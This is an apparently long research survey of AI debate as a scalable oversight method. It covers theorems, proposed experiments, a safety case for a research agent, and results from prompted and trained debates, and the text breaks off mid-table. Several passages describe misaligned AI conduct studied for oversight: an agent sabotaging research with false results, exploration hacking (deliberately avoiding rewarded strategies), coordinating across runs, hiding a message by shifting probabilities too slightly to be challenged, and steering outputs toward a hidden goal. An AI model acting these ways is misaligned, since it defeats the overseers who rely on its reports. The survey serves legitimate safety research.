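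Depth also limits what researchers can learn from rewards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues predict that Alice's average payoff will show whether prover-estimator training has succeeded. Suppose individual payoffs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a developer wants to tell an Alice who is always right from one who is right 90% of the time. With one split and ρ = 5/3, the honest payoff is 0.36, so the two averages differ by 0.036. It takes about 770 debates for that difference to be twice the standard error. With ten splits and ρ = 2, the same test takes about 420 million debates.

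### Tests that would come closer

In a formal game, an experimenter can break one assumption at a time. In a small prime-counting debate, a computer can calculate the best move at every point, so the experimenter can measure how often each debater finds it and how this changes with the number of rounds. A program can act as a perfect judge. The experimenter can then add one error to the program, such as classifying 91 as prime, and see whether trained debaters learn to steer the debate towards it.

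Experimenters could use factoring to test for obfuscation. The experimenter multiplies two primes and gives both debaters the product. The claim to debate is that the product is prime, and the experimenter already knows the factors that disprove it. The debaters can factor small products but not large enough ones. Each debater bets on which of ten intervals contains a factor. If neither is right more than 10% of the time, neither can locate the flaw. With about 144 debates, a success rate of 15% would be two standard errors above chance. The theory predicts that as the numbers grow, false claims will start to survive in ordinary recursive debate, but that a well-trained Bob in prover-estimator debate will keep Alice's reward for them near zero.

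These games have exact rules for combining subclaims, which most arguments in ordinary language lack. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of more natural material, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other specialist subjects, including the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked to show the errors, so an experimenter can check whether the winning debater pointed to the real flaw or won with a bad argument.

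This would help explain why accuracy falls on harder questions. Judges might find the debates harder to follow, without favouring either side. Or arguing for the truth might give debaters less of an advantage, so that they argue for something false more often. Both explanations can produce the same accuracy figures, but only the second gives debaters a reason to be dishonest.

Recchia and colleagues found that recognising a flawed solution and identifying its flaw are different skills. On graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 0.80 out of 1 at separating correct solutions from flawed ones, but the best result for naming the first error was 69%. Part of the programming data consists of arguments that give the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason. The best model explained the error in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%. A debate judge could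 similarly choose the right side because of a mistaken criticism.

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and many matched or beat the experts. An experimenter using today's stronger models as debaters would need harder flaws, but could still use the older models as weak judges. The experimenter could choose flaws that the debaters find nearly always, half the time or hardly ever. Only the last group comes close to obfuscation, and only if the debaters know something is wrong. The annotations also have limits, since the model o3's account of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time when it received the correct science solution alongside the flawed one. Many of the flaws are also artificial, and models trained to win debates might produce different ones.

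Pfau's "proof advice" problems, which are questions about which theorems a textbook proof uses, would test whether stable arguments exist for matters of judgement. They are also information-gap tasks, because only the debaters see the proof, but the debaters have to argue about what an author would find natural, much as researchers argue about which experiment to run next. Pfau expects models to apply much of what they learn on checkable questions to looser ones even without debate. Such experiments should therefore also measure how much debate training improves on this, and what drawbacks it has.

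### How strong should the evidence be?

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that oversight experiments since the 2018 paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. He thought that, as a result, too little empirical work had examined the details. He hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets built to probe obfuscation.

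An experiment can be underpowered because it includes too few debates. Suppose one question in 50 leads to an obfuscated argument that always fools the judge, who is otherwise right about 80% of the time. This lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. With 500 debates, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so average accuracy would not reveal the problem. A larger sample would help, but not if the tasks are too simple for obfuscation to arise.

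Barnes agreed with Irving and wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She thought experimenters should ask "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability", rather than whether debate beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Testing for a significant margin requires many debates, so each one has to be quick and shallow. For example, an experiment needs about 1,250 debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 75%. But 59 debates without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that reliability is above 95%, and a judge could spend a whole day on each one.

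Barnes's standard also suits the purpose better. A method that raises accuracy from 70% to 75% still gives the wrong reward on a quarter of questions, and a model in training can learn to exploit those errors. But reliability has to be high on questions that an honest judge working alone would get wrong, because the judge could meet the standard on easy questions without debate.

### What a deployed system would also need

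A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developers plan to use it. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours at a time, doing work that would take a person one to two weeks. It then returns a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The case rests on four claims:

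| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | A proof that suitable models exist, signs that training has levelled off, and a guarantee that the agent has not avoided rewarding strategies | Nobody knows how to provide that guarantee |
| The agent rarely makes mistakes at such an equilibrium | A proof about the protocol and tests of human judgement | Unstable arguments and systematic human error |
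| Mistakes stay rare in use | Continued training with the same rewards | It works only if a few mistakes do little harm |
| Rare mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The agent might coordinate its actions across runs |

The debate theorems support the second claim and part of the first. Training could level off at a poor equilibrium through exploration hacking, in which the agent deliberately avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for this, such as training Bob further against a fixed Alice, but describe exploration hacking as a major gap.

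A theorem alone can't establish the second claim. The proof compares debate with an enormous computation that explores every possible argument and asks a person about each endpoint. Someone still has to show that this computation would give true answers. It might not, because people who see only the endpoints may not notice when a word changes meaning between subclaims. Cross-examination can catch this trick, but prover-estimator debate can't.

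The fourth claim depends on a very low error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs five bad ones to sabotage the work. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of five or more bad actions is about 0.4%. At 1% per action, it is about 97%. To guarantee an error rate of 0.1% with Theorem 6.2, ε must be 0.02%. With ten splits and ρ = 2, provability and stability may then each fail on only about one question in ten million. Showing by sampling alone, with 95% confidence, that failures are this rare would take about 30 million questions with no failures. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a real system might do well without meeting it, though the theorem would not explain why.

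Mistakes may not be independent either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that AI systems with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Buhl and colleagues allow for some of this by assuming that every mistake is as harmful as possible.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. In established safety-critical industries, safety cases guide decisions throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after development. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. Their open questions include whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium and whether obfuscated arguments appear as predicted.

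### Errors in human judgement

Tests on questions with known answers can miss systematic human error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions. This share depends on which questions they are asked. The judge who was wrong only about 91 erred on fewer than 1% of the numbers up to 128, but that one error let a false total win the prime-counting debate. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't ensure a low one on the questions that trained debaters choose. Experimenters can record those questions, but they may not know the right answers.

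Irving proposes a rule that would make debate more robust. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions, and he may replace the human answer to any question in that set. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds when the human answers to that fraction of questions are wrong. The rule also makes some true claims impossible to defend. If ε is 1% and a specialist topic makes up 0.5% of questions, Bob can replace every human answer about that topic.

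The researcher Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes give better answers, which would allow developers to estimate ε if they know the distribution of questions. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that this wasn't a great option, since it sets ε by usefulness rather than safety.

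### Choices that accuracy doesn't measure

A model can also do harm without giving a wrong answer. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Every suggestion is sound, but the system never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter replied that debate could handle this case if the second debater pointed out the omission and the judge recognised its importance. Subtler choices would remain a problem, such as which of many working versions of a program to write.

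Pfau and Irving's remedy is another game, in which Bob secretly chooses a test for "evil" outputs before Alice produces her output. If hers fails the test, Bob can win by producing one of similar quality that passes. Alice therefore does best to vary her choices instead of always favouring those that serve a hidden goal. The first, modest aim is to make the chance of a bad output one half, which requires every bad output to have a good one of similar quality nearby. The commenter objected that the game might push a well-behaved Alice towards bad outputs half the time. The reply was that Alice would have trouble serving the same hidden goal across many tasks, which might be enough where no single output can cause a disaster.

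In a comment on the post, a co-author described a test that would give confidence in the method. Researchers would first train a model to write code with security holes, then train it on the game and see whether the rate of holes returned to normal. An ordinary accuracy test could miss the holes, because code that has them can still do what the user asked.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves a similar result for the doubly-efficient protocol in which Alice states probabilities. The rules have to tolerate small errors, and Alice can use that tolerance to send a message. Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to signal whether neglected maintenance was the cause. She raises all her probabilities slightly if it was and lowers them slightly if it wasn't. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, but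 together they change the transcript enough to reveal the answer.

For a computation with Lipschitz constant K = 1, the theorem allows shifts of just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. If the original computation says "yes" 70% of the time, Alice still wins between about 69% and 71% of debates against an honest Bob. The information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, so a one-bit message takes on the order of six million steps. This assumes the judge sees the whole transcript and every step is uncertain.

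As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps. A constant shift shows up in this average because random errors tend to cancel out. With a window of 10,000 steps, Bob can catch shifts of about 0.007 percentage points. These challenges give the judge more work, and smaller shifts can still go unnoticed. To test for the leak, an experimenter could give the transcripts to a separate model and check whether it guesses the hidden fact more often than chance.

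## What have debates between prompted language models shown?

Debate between prompted language models has helped judges most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When judges could see the whole question, debate made some more accurate and others less accurate, and in one experiment it led the judge to accept 90% of wrong solutions. These results can't refute the theorems, because prompting doesn't bring debaters to an equilibrium. They do show cases where some of the theorems' assumptions fail, above all the assumption that the judge is accurate.

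### Hidden pixels and hidden stories

The first debate experiment, run by Irving and colleagues in 2018, didn't use language models. Debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, which tried to name the digit. With six pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% with one. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. This supports the idea that a judge can reach the right verdict from a small part of a long input. But the debaters could only show pixels, which can't be false, so the experiment didn't test arguments that could contain a flaw.

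*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the image with a story from the QuALITY dataset. Two language models read the story, argued for different answers to a question about it, and quoted passages as evidence. The judge saw the debate but not the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo, 76% after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and 60% when they had no help. The judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debate than after consultancy.

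About two-thirds of these judges' errors occurred because the honest debater quoted the wrong passages. The story contained better evidence that the debater didn't use, so the assumption of optimal play failed. The study also selected debaters for persuasiveness, which goes a step beyond prompting. Khan and colleagues noted that their evidence came from one domain and that future models may surpass their human supervisors in ways other than having more information.

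### When the judge sees the whole question

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. When the researchers assigned the consultant its answer at random, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone on reading tasks where the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed on tasks without a hidden text.

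The two comparisons can give different impressions because consultancy with assigned answers is easy to beat. Suppose a judge believes whatever a consultant says. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right on 50% of questions. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right on 80% of questions, the judge is also right on 80%. A debate that produced 70% accuracy would therefore beat consultancy with assigned answers but do worse than consultancy where the consultant chooses.

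The better consultancy baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to ordinary use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. A consultant that chooses its answer freely is closer to those conditions, because nobody assigns a deployed model a wrong answer. The theorems, however, have to cover a debater who lies whenever lying is to its advantage, which is closer to a consultant assigned a false claim. The judge's unaided accuracy is a more direct baseline for testing whether debate lets a judge supervise answers beyond the judge's own ability. Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave no consistent gain over that baseline when no text was hidden from the judge.

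These debates also leave out the part of the theory that lets a judge check long arguments. The debaters write speeches, and no rule requires them to divide a claim into subclaims or lead the judge to a single step he can verify. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. A free-form debate can test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, but not whether a protocol reduces a huge computation to a single question.

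### Stronger debaters or stronger judges?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the judge's success changes with the gap in ability. They paired many models as judges and debaters and gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the debaters' rating is D and the judge's is J, the judge succeeds with probability

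1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

A judge with an equal rating succeeds 50% of the time, and a judge rated 400 points lower succeeds 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. We would expect this if stronger models improve equally at arguing for truth and for falsehood. Results were similar for questions about stories and for logic puzzles, but on a fourth dataset, BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat.

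Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to calculate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the overseer's general rating is 400 points below that of the system it oversees. The figures for three other oversight games, such as finding a backdoor in a program, were between 9.4% and 13.5%. The comparison may overstate debate's advantage. The debates followed the design of Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge chooses between two answers. If these judges did the same, tossing a coin would have succeeded 50% of the time. The calculated success rates fall further as the overseen system becomes stronger.

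On TruthfulQA, the results depended on the judge's ability but not on the debaters'. Irving and colleagues had in mind a threshold of judge ability above which only the debaters' ability matters, and these judges were probably still below it. Kenton and colleagues, however, found some evidence that stronger debaters make judges more accurate, so the pattern may depend on the task. Both studies varied the models but not the size of the questions, so neither provides evidence about the theorems on how the judge's work grows with the size of the problem.

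### When both debaters are wrong

Researchers usually assign each debater one of two answers, which guarantees that one debater is right. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) let the models choose their own positions. In some debates, two models each proposed a solution, and in others, a critic responded to one model's solution. The judge could rule that both sides were right or that both were wrong.

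The tasks were programming problems with automatic tests, from the BigCodeBench+ dataset, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The weaker GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's debates, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and tied with it in four. It led to more accurate verdicts in the remaining comparison, where the researchers had selected the best of four speeches.

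In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the proposed solutions were about as accurate as judges who also read the arguments, and sometimes more accurate. Judges did better than when they solved the problem alone, but the improvement came from seeing a stronger model's solution.

Debate did most damage on the programming problems when two GPT-5-mini models each proposed a solution:

| What the judge saw | Wrong solutions the judge accepted |
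|---|---|
| The solutions only | 30% |
| The solutions and a separate defence of each | 39% |
| The solutions and a debate | 90% |

When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was right 62% of the time after the separate defences and 11% of the time after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Compared with showing the judge no speeches, debates with two proposed solutions changed 21% of verdicts, and 76% of those changes were from right to wrong.

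The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume one honest debater and here neither debater defended a correct answer. In the 2018 zero-sum game, training should make this rare, because a debater could win by switching to the right answer. Prompted models haven't been trained this way, and two copies of one model may well share a misconception. A developer who used prompted debate to check a model's work would get the worst verdicts where the model was wrong.

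The study also shows how much benchmark faults can affect measured accuracy. Of the 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous descriptions. Repairing them raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, more than most effects that researchers have attributed to debate. The debates helped expose these faults, because two models that disagreed about a solution had often interpreted the task differently.

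### When a critic helps

Three months later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reported gains from debate on tasks of the same kind, though only for some models. A stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

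They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. They also checked how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of summarising what the debaters had written.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checks for itself: consultancy | Judge checks for itself: debate |
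|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

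In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was without any speeches. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from listening. Those judges also largely stopped checking once a critic had spoken, and took its opinion on trust. The successful judges tested what the critic said, for example by tracing the program on the input where the critic said it would fail.

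With five pairings, it is hard to tell what made the difference. The May paper reports that the judge's ability doesn't predict where debate helps. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June rewrite that adds mathematics problems, instead describes a threshold of judge ability above which debate helps. Among the three programming pairings, the judge that benefited was also the best at solving the problems alone, with 65% against 59% and 52%. More pairings of a strong judge with a poor critic, or a weak judge with a good critic, would separate the explanations.

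The results also depend on the choice of score. In the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a commenter objected that F1 favours judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50 if it says "correct" half the time, but only about 0.40 if it says "correct" 90% of the time. Debate could therefore raise macro-F1 by about 0.10 just by making a judge say "correct" less often. The authors replied that plain accuracy has the opposite bias. In one consultancy, a judge that always agreed with the proposer scored 60.8% on accuracy but only 0.378 on macro-F1.

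The error rates suggest that debate made the judge more accurate and not just more sceptical, since a more sceptical judge would also have rejected more correct solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. The size of the effect is less certain, because a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3. Extra computing doesn't seem to explain the gain, because adding a second consultant on the programming problems did not close the gap with debate.

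These results bear on two assumptions: that Bob can find a flaw in a false claim, and that the judge can check what Bob points to. Debate helped where both held to a useful degree. But the critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win, so the experiment did not test what happens when a critic gains by attacking a correct solution. The paper's discussion section calls this format "collaborative debate".

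It also did not test the advantage of long debates. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement were just as accurate as judges who saw the full debate, and gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. In theory, one proposal and one reply are enough when the judge can check the reply directly, as with an input that makes a program fail. Further rounds should help only when the reply itself needs an argument that the judge can't assess.

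### People as judges

The judge in the theorems represents a person, and people have prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Despite their different prior beliefs, both groups gained about seven points from debate.

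Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know about, including mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and neither had a text that the judge couldn't see.

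Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Debate corrected some false beliefs but did not make these judges reliable. The debate figures match 38 correct answers from 92 people before debate and 53 after. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy after debate runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

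Confidence helped to identify the more accurate judgements. Carro and colleagues found 75% accuracy among judgements in which people reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, compared with 61% for all judgements in that analysis. The high-confidence group made up 28% of the judgements, and even its accuracy was far below Barnes's standard for debate experiments, which is to reach the right answer with very high reliability.

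Combining judges' votes also seemed to help. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, the share of correct decisions rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another before voting did not raise it further.

Language models behaved differently from people as judges. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models started with far more right answers than the people did, so they had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to abandon.

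To make the comparison closer, the researchers told the models to hold a true or a false general belief. With that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. But a model that keeps its false belief after a debate may be following its instructions, unlike a person who remains unconvinced.

Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for several independent judges in a majority vote. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up during discussion in 25.8% of cases, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it in only 17.7%. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, lone judges gave up right answers less often (11.1%) than they corrected wrong ones (27.8%).

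Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a single line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. A debater that needs this rule to keep defending a falsehood is probably a less effective liar than the same model could become, and the theorems have to hold against the most effective liar.

### Protocols borrowed from proof theory

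Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, took their format from single-prover interactive proofs. They call it prover-verifier deliberation, and it works with untrained models:

1. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the subclaim it finds most suspicious.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends that subclaim and may change its answer.
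4. The exchange ends when the verifier accepts or rejects, or after 12 turns by the verifier.

An answer counts as trustworthy if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The purpose is to identify these answers so that a system could pass the others to a person or a stronger model.

The researchers used two sets of questions, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The published percentages make it possible to work out how often each verifier accepted right and wrong answers. These two rates are the experimental counterparts of completeness and soundness:

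| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, made to challenge at least once | 73% | 33% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 33% |
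| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 39% |

A proof system needs to accept right answers more than half the time and wrong answers less than half the time. Haiku did not meet this requirement on GPQA Diamond, where it accepted 24 of the 46 wrong answers. When it was made to raise at least one challenge, it accepted a third of the wrong answers. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only two of 44 wrong answers but rejected almost half of the right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to its lack of knowledge, saying that it challenged what it partly recognised and accepted what it couldn't evaluate at all.

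In a formal proof system, adding rounds quickly reduces the chance of accepting a false claim. If the claim has a 50% chance of surviving each challenge, its chance of surviving 12 is about 1 in 4,000. This calculation requires each round to give an independent chance of detection, as the random choices in Shamir's protocol do. A language model chooses its challenges by judgement, so if it doesn't know the relevant chemistry, it is likely to miss the same error every time. It can also stop too early. When Haiku was free to accept immediately, it averaged only 1.7 rounds.

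Sedoc and colleagues state that formal completeness and soundness do not carry over to untrained models. They also assume an honest prover that defends the answer it judges best. The wrong answers in the table are therefore honest mistakes. A prover that tried to deceive the verifier could mislead it more often, and soundness in the theorems has to hold against such a prover.

A simpler method did at least as well for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked each GPQA question eight times, the model gave the same answer every time on 72% of questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Deliberation with a compulsory challenge approved 65% of answers, of which 89.9% were right. It used about six model calls rather than eight, or about three without the compulsory challenge. But the two methods make different mistakes, and on the 54% of questions where both approved the answer, 96.3% of the answers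 were right.

Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) follows the theory more closely. According to Sedoc and colleagues, it proves that the protocol can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and it trains provers and verifiers on tasks with checkable answers, aiming for an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium. It therefore addresses the equilibrium assumption, which prompting does not address.

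Guan and Hou ran prover-estimator debate itself with models not trained for debate, as a baseline for their training experiment. Alice and Bob were copies of the very small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They debated 300 questions about stories from QuALITY, and both could read the story. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the person who judges the last subclaim.

The researchers measured Bob's probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Bob's scores varied widely between sets of debates and showed no trend, as we would expect when neither model is learning. A few sets had a perfect score of zero only because Bob gave no valid probability, which left the program with nothing to score.

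This baseline used the protocol's moves but did not meet the conditions of its theorem. Bob could give a separate probability for each subclaim, whereas the corrected protocol requires a joint distribution. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers built no arguments with hidden flaws, so the problem the protocol was designed to solve may never have occurred.

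## What happens when language models are trained to win debates?

Debaters trained to win adapt to their judge and opponent, so their play can move towards the equilibria that the theorems describe. Results so far are mixed. In the first attempt to train prover-estimator debate, small models learned almost nothing. In a simpler kind of debate, much stronger models became more accurate and stayed accurate, but only after researchers limited how much the critic could write. For each experiment, we can ask whether debaters that won more were also right more often, and whether play came close to an equilibrium.

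Early work could answer only part of the first question. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on two-option questions about QuALITY stories. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Judges became more accurate, so practice at winning helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. But the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, which was wrong half the time, whereas the theorems are about whether Alice gives the right answer when she is free to choose.

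### The attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was the right answer to a question about a QuALITY story. Alice and Bob started as copies of the same model but had separate weights, so that each could specialise. Each training iteration had up to three steps:

1. The models held three complete debates about each claim in a batch, and a larger model labelled the subclaims true or false.
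2. Bob adjusted his probabilities towards those labels, using the Brier score as his loss.
3. In every fifth iteration, Alice learned from her rewards by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

In the runs with the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6. His Brier score was noisy, though without the worst spikes seen in the untrained baseline. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. The measured distance between her policy and the original model stayed almost flat, so a frozen model in her place would probably have behaved the same way. The larger models did little better, with Alice's reward staying near zero. In a sample debate from the trained 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

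### Is the failure structural?

Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale. In their view, a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even if gradient-based training never finds that equilibrium. But they also list small models, shallow debates, noisy labels and the lack of any measure of obfuscation as limits of the study, and say the results don't refute the theory.

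Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that the models hardly learned, so they are weak evidence about the protocol's incentives. Alice received one update every five iterations, or about 20 in a run of 100. Her policy barely changed and play did not approach an equilibrium, which contradicts the claim in the abstract that agents "converge to degenerate strategies". Since Alice never began to win more, the experiment can't show whether winning more would have made her more accurate.

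Bob's training also differed from the protocol. Under the rules, he loses whatever Alice gains, and a person judges only the last subclaim. Guan and Hou instead trained him on truth labels for the subclaims. Labels should be easier to learn from, because each one directly specifies the judgment he should have made, but they would not exist for the questions debate is meant to handle. Bob made little progress even with them. The protocol's zero-sum reward can't explain this, because he never received it. More likely, such a small model struggles to judge claims about a story of several thousand words, and muddled subclaims and unreliable labels made the task harder.

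Alice's near-zero reward is also hard to interpret. The corrected theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees an honest Alice only 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/8 for two splits and ρ = 2, and noise could easily hide a reward of that size. We can't compare her reward with this threshold anyway, because Guan and Hou calculated the reward from the labels in their own way. They also worked from the 2025 version of the protocol, and their paper came out a month before the correction, so the guarantee they set out to test did not hold as stated.

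A comparison with other methods would have helped explain the failure. The paper describes two, a single model that answers directly and a recursive debate in which Bob picks a subclaim to attack, but gives no results for either. If all three methods had failed, weak models or noisy labels would be the likely cause. If only prover-estimator debate had failed, the structural explanation would be more convincing. The failure at three model sizes is some evidence for the structural explanation, but the 8-billion-parameter run, which took four days, lasted only 120 iterations, or about 24 updates to Alice on the same schedule.

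The theorem guarantees only that a suitable Bob exists, and a model with a billion parameters may be too small to be one. A model that can't write relevant subclaims is also unlikely to meet the conditions of provability and stability. The experiment therefore shows that these models lacked the abilities the game requires, which is not evidence against the theorem.

Guan and Hou propose a better order of work. Researchers would first make sure the labels are reliable, then collect coherent subclaims from an untrained model and train Bob on those until his probabilities are accurate. They would then train both debaters together and finally test them on arguments with hidden flaws. If the joint training failed after the earlier stages succeeded, that would be real evidence of a structural problem.

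### A solver and a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on a simpler debate. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts supply the reward. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob writes a short critique, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is right. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The same model plays Alice and Bob, so they have the same abilities, but Bob can't see Alice's private reasoning.

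The researchers knew the right answers, but in the debates they used them only to measure accuracy. They compared debate with a version without Bob and with training directly on the right answers:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
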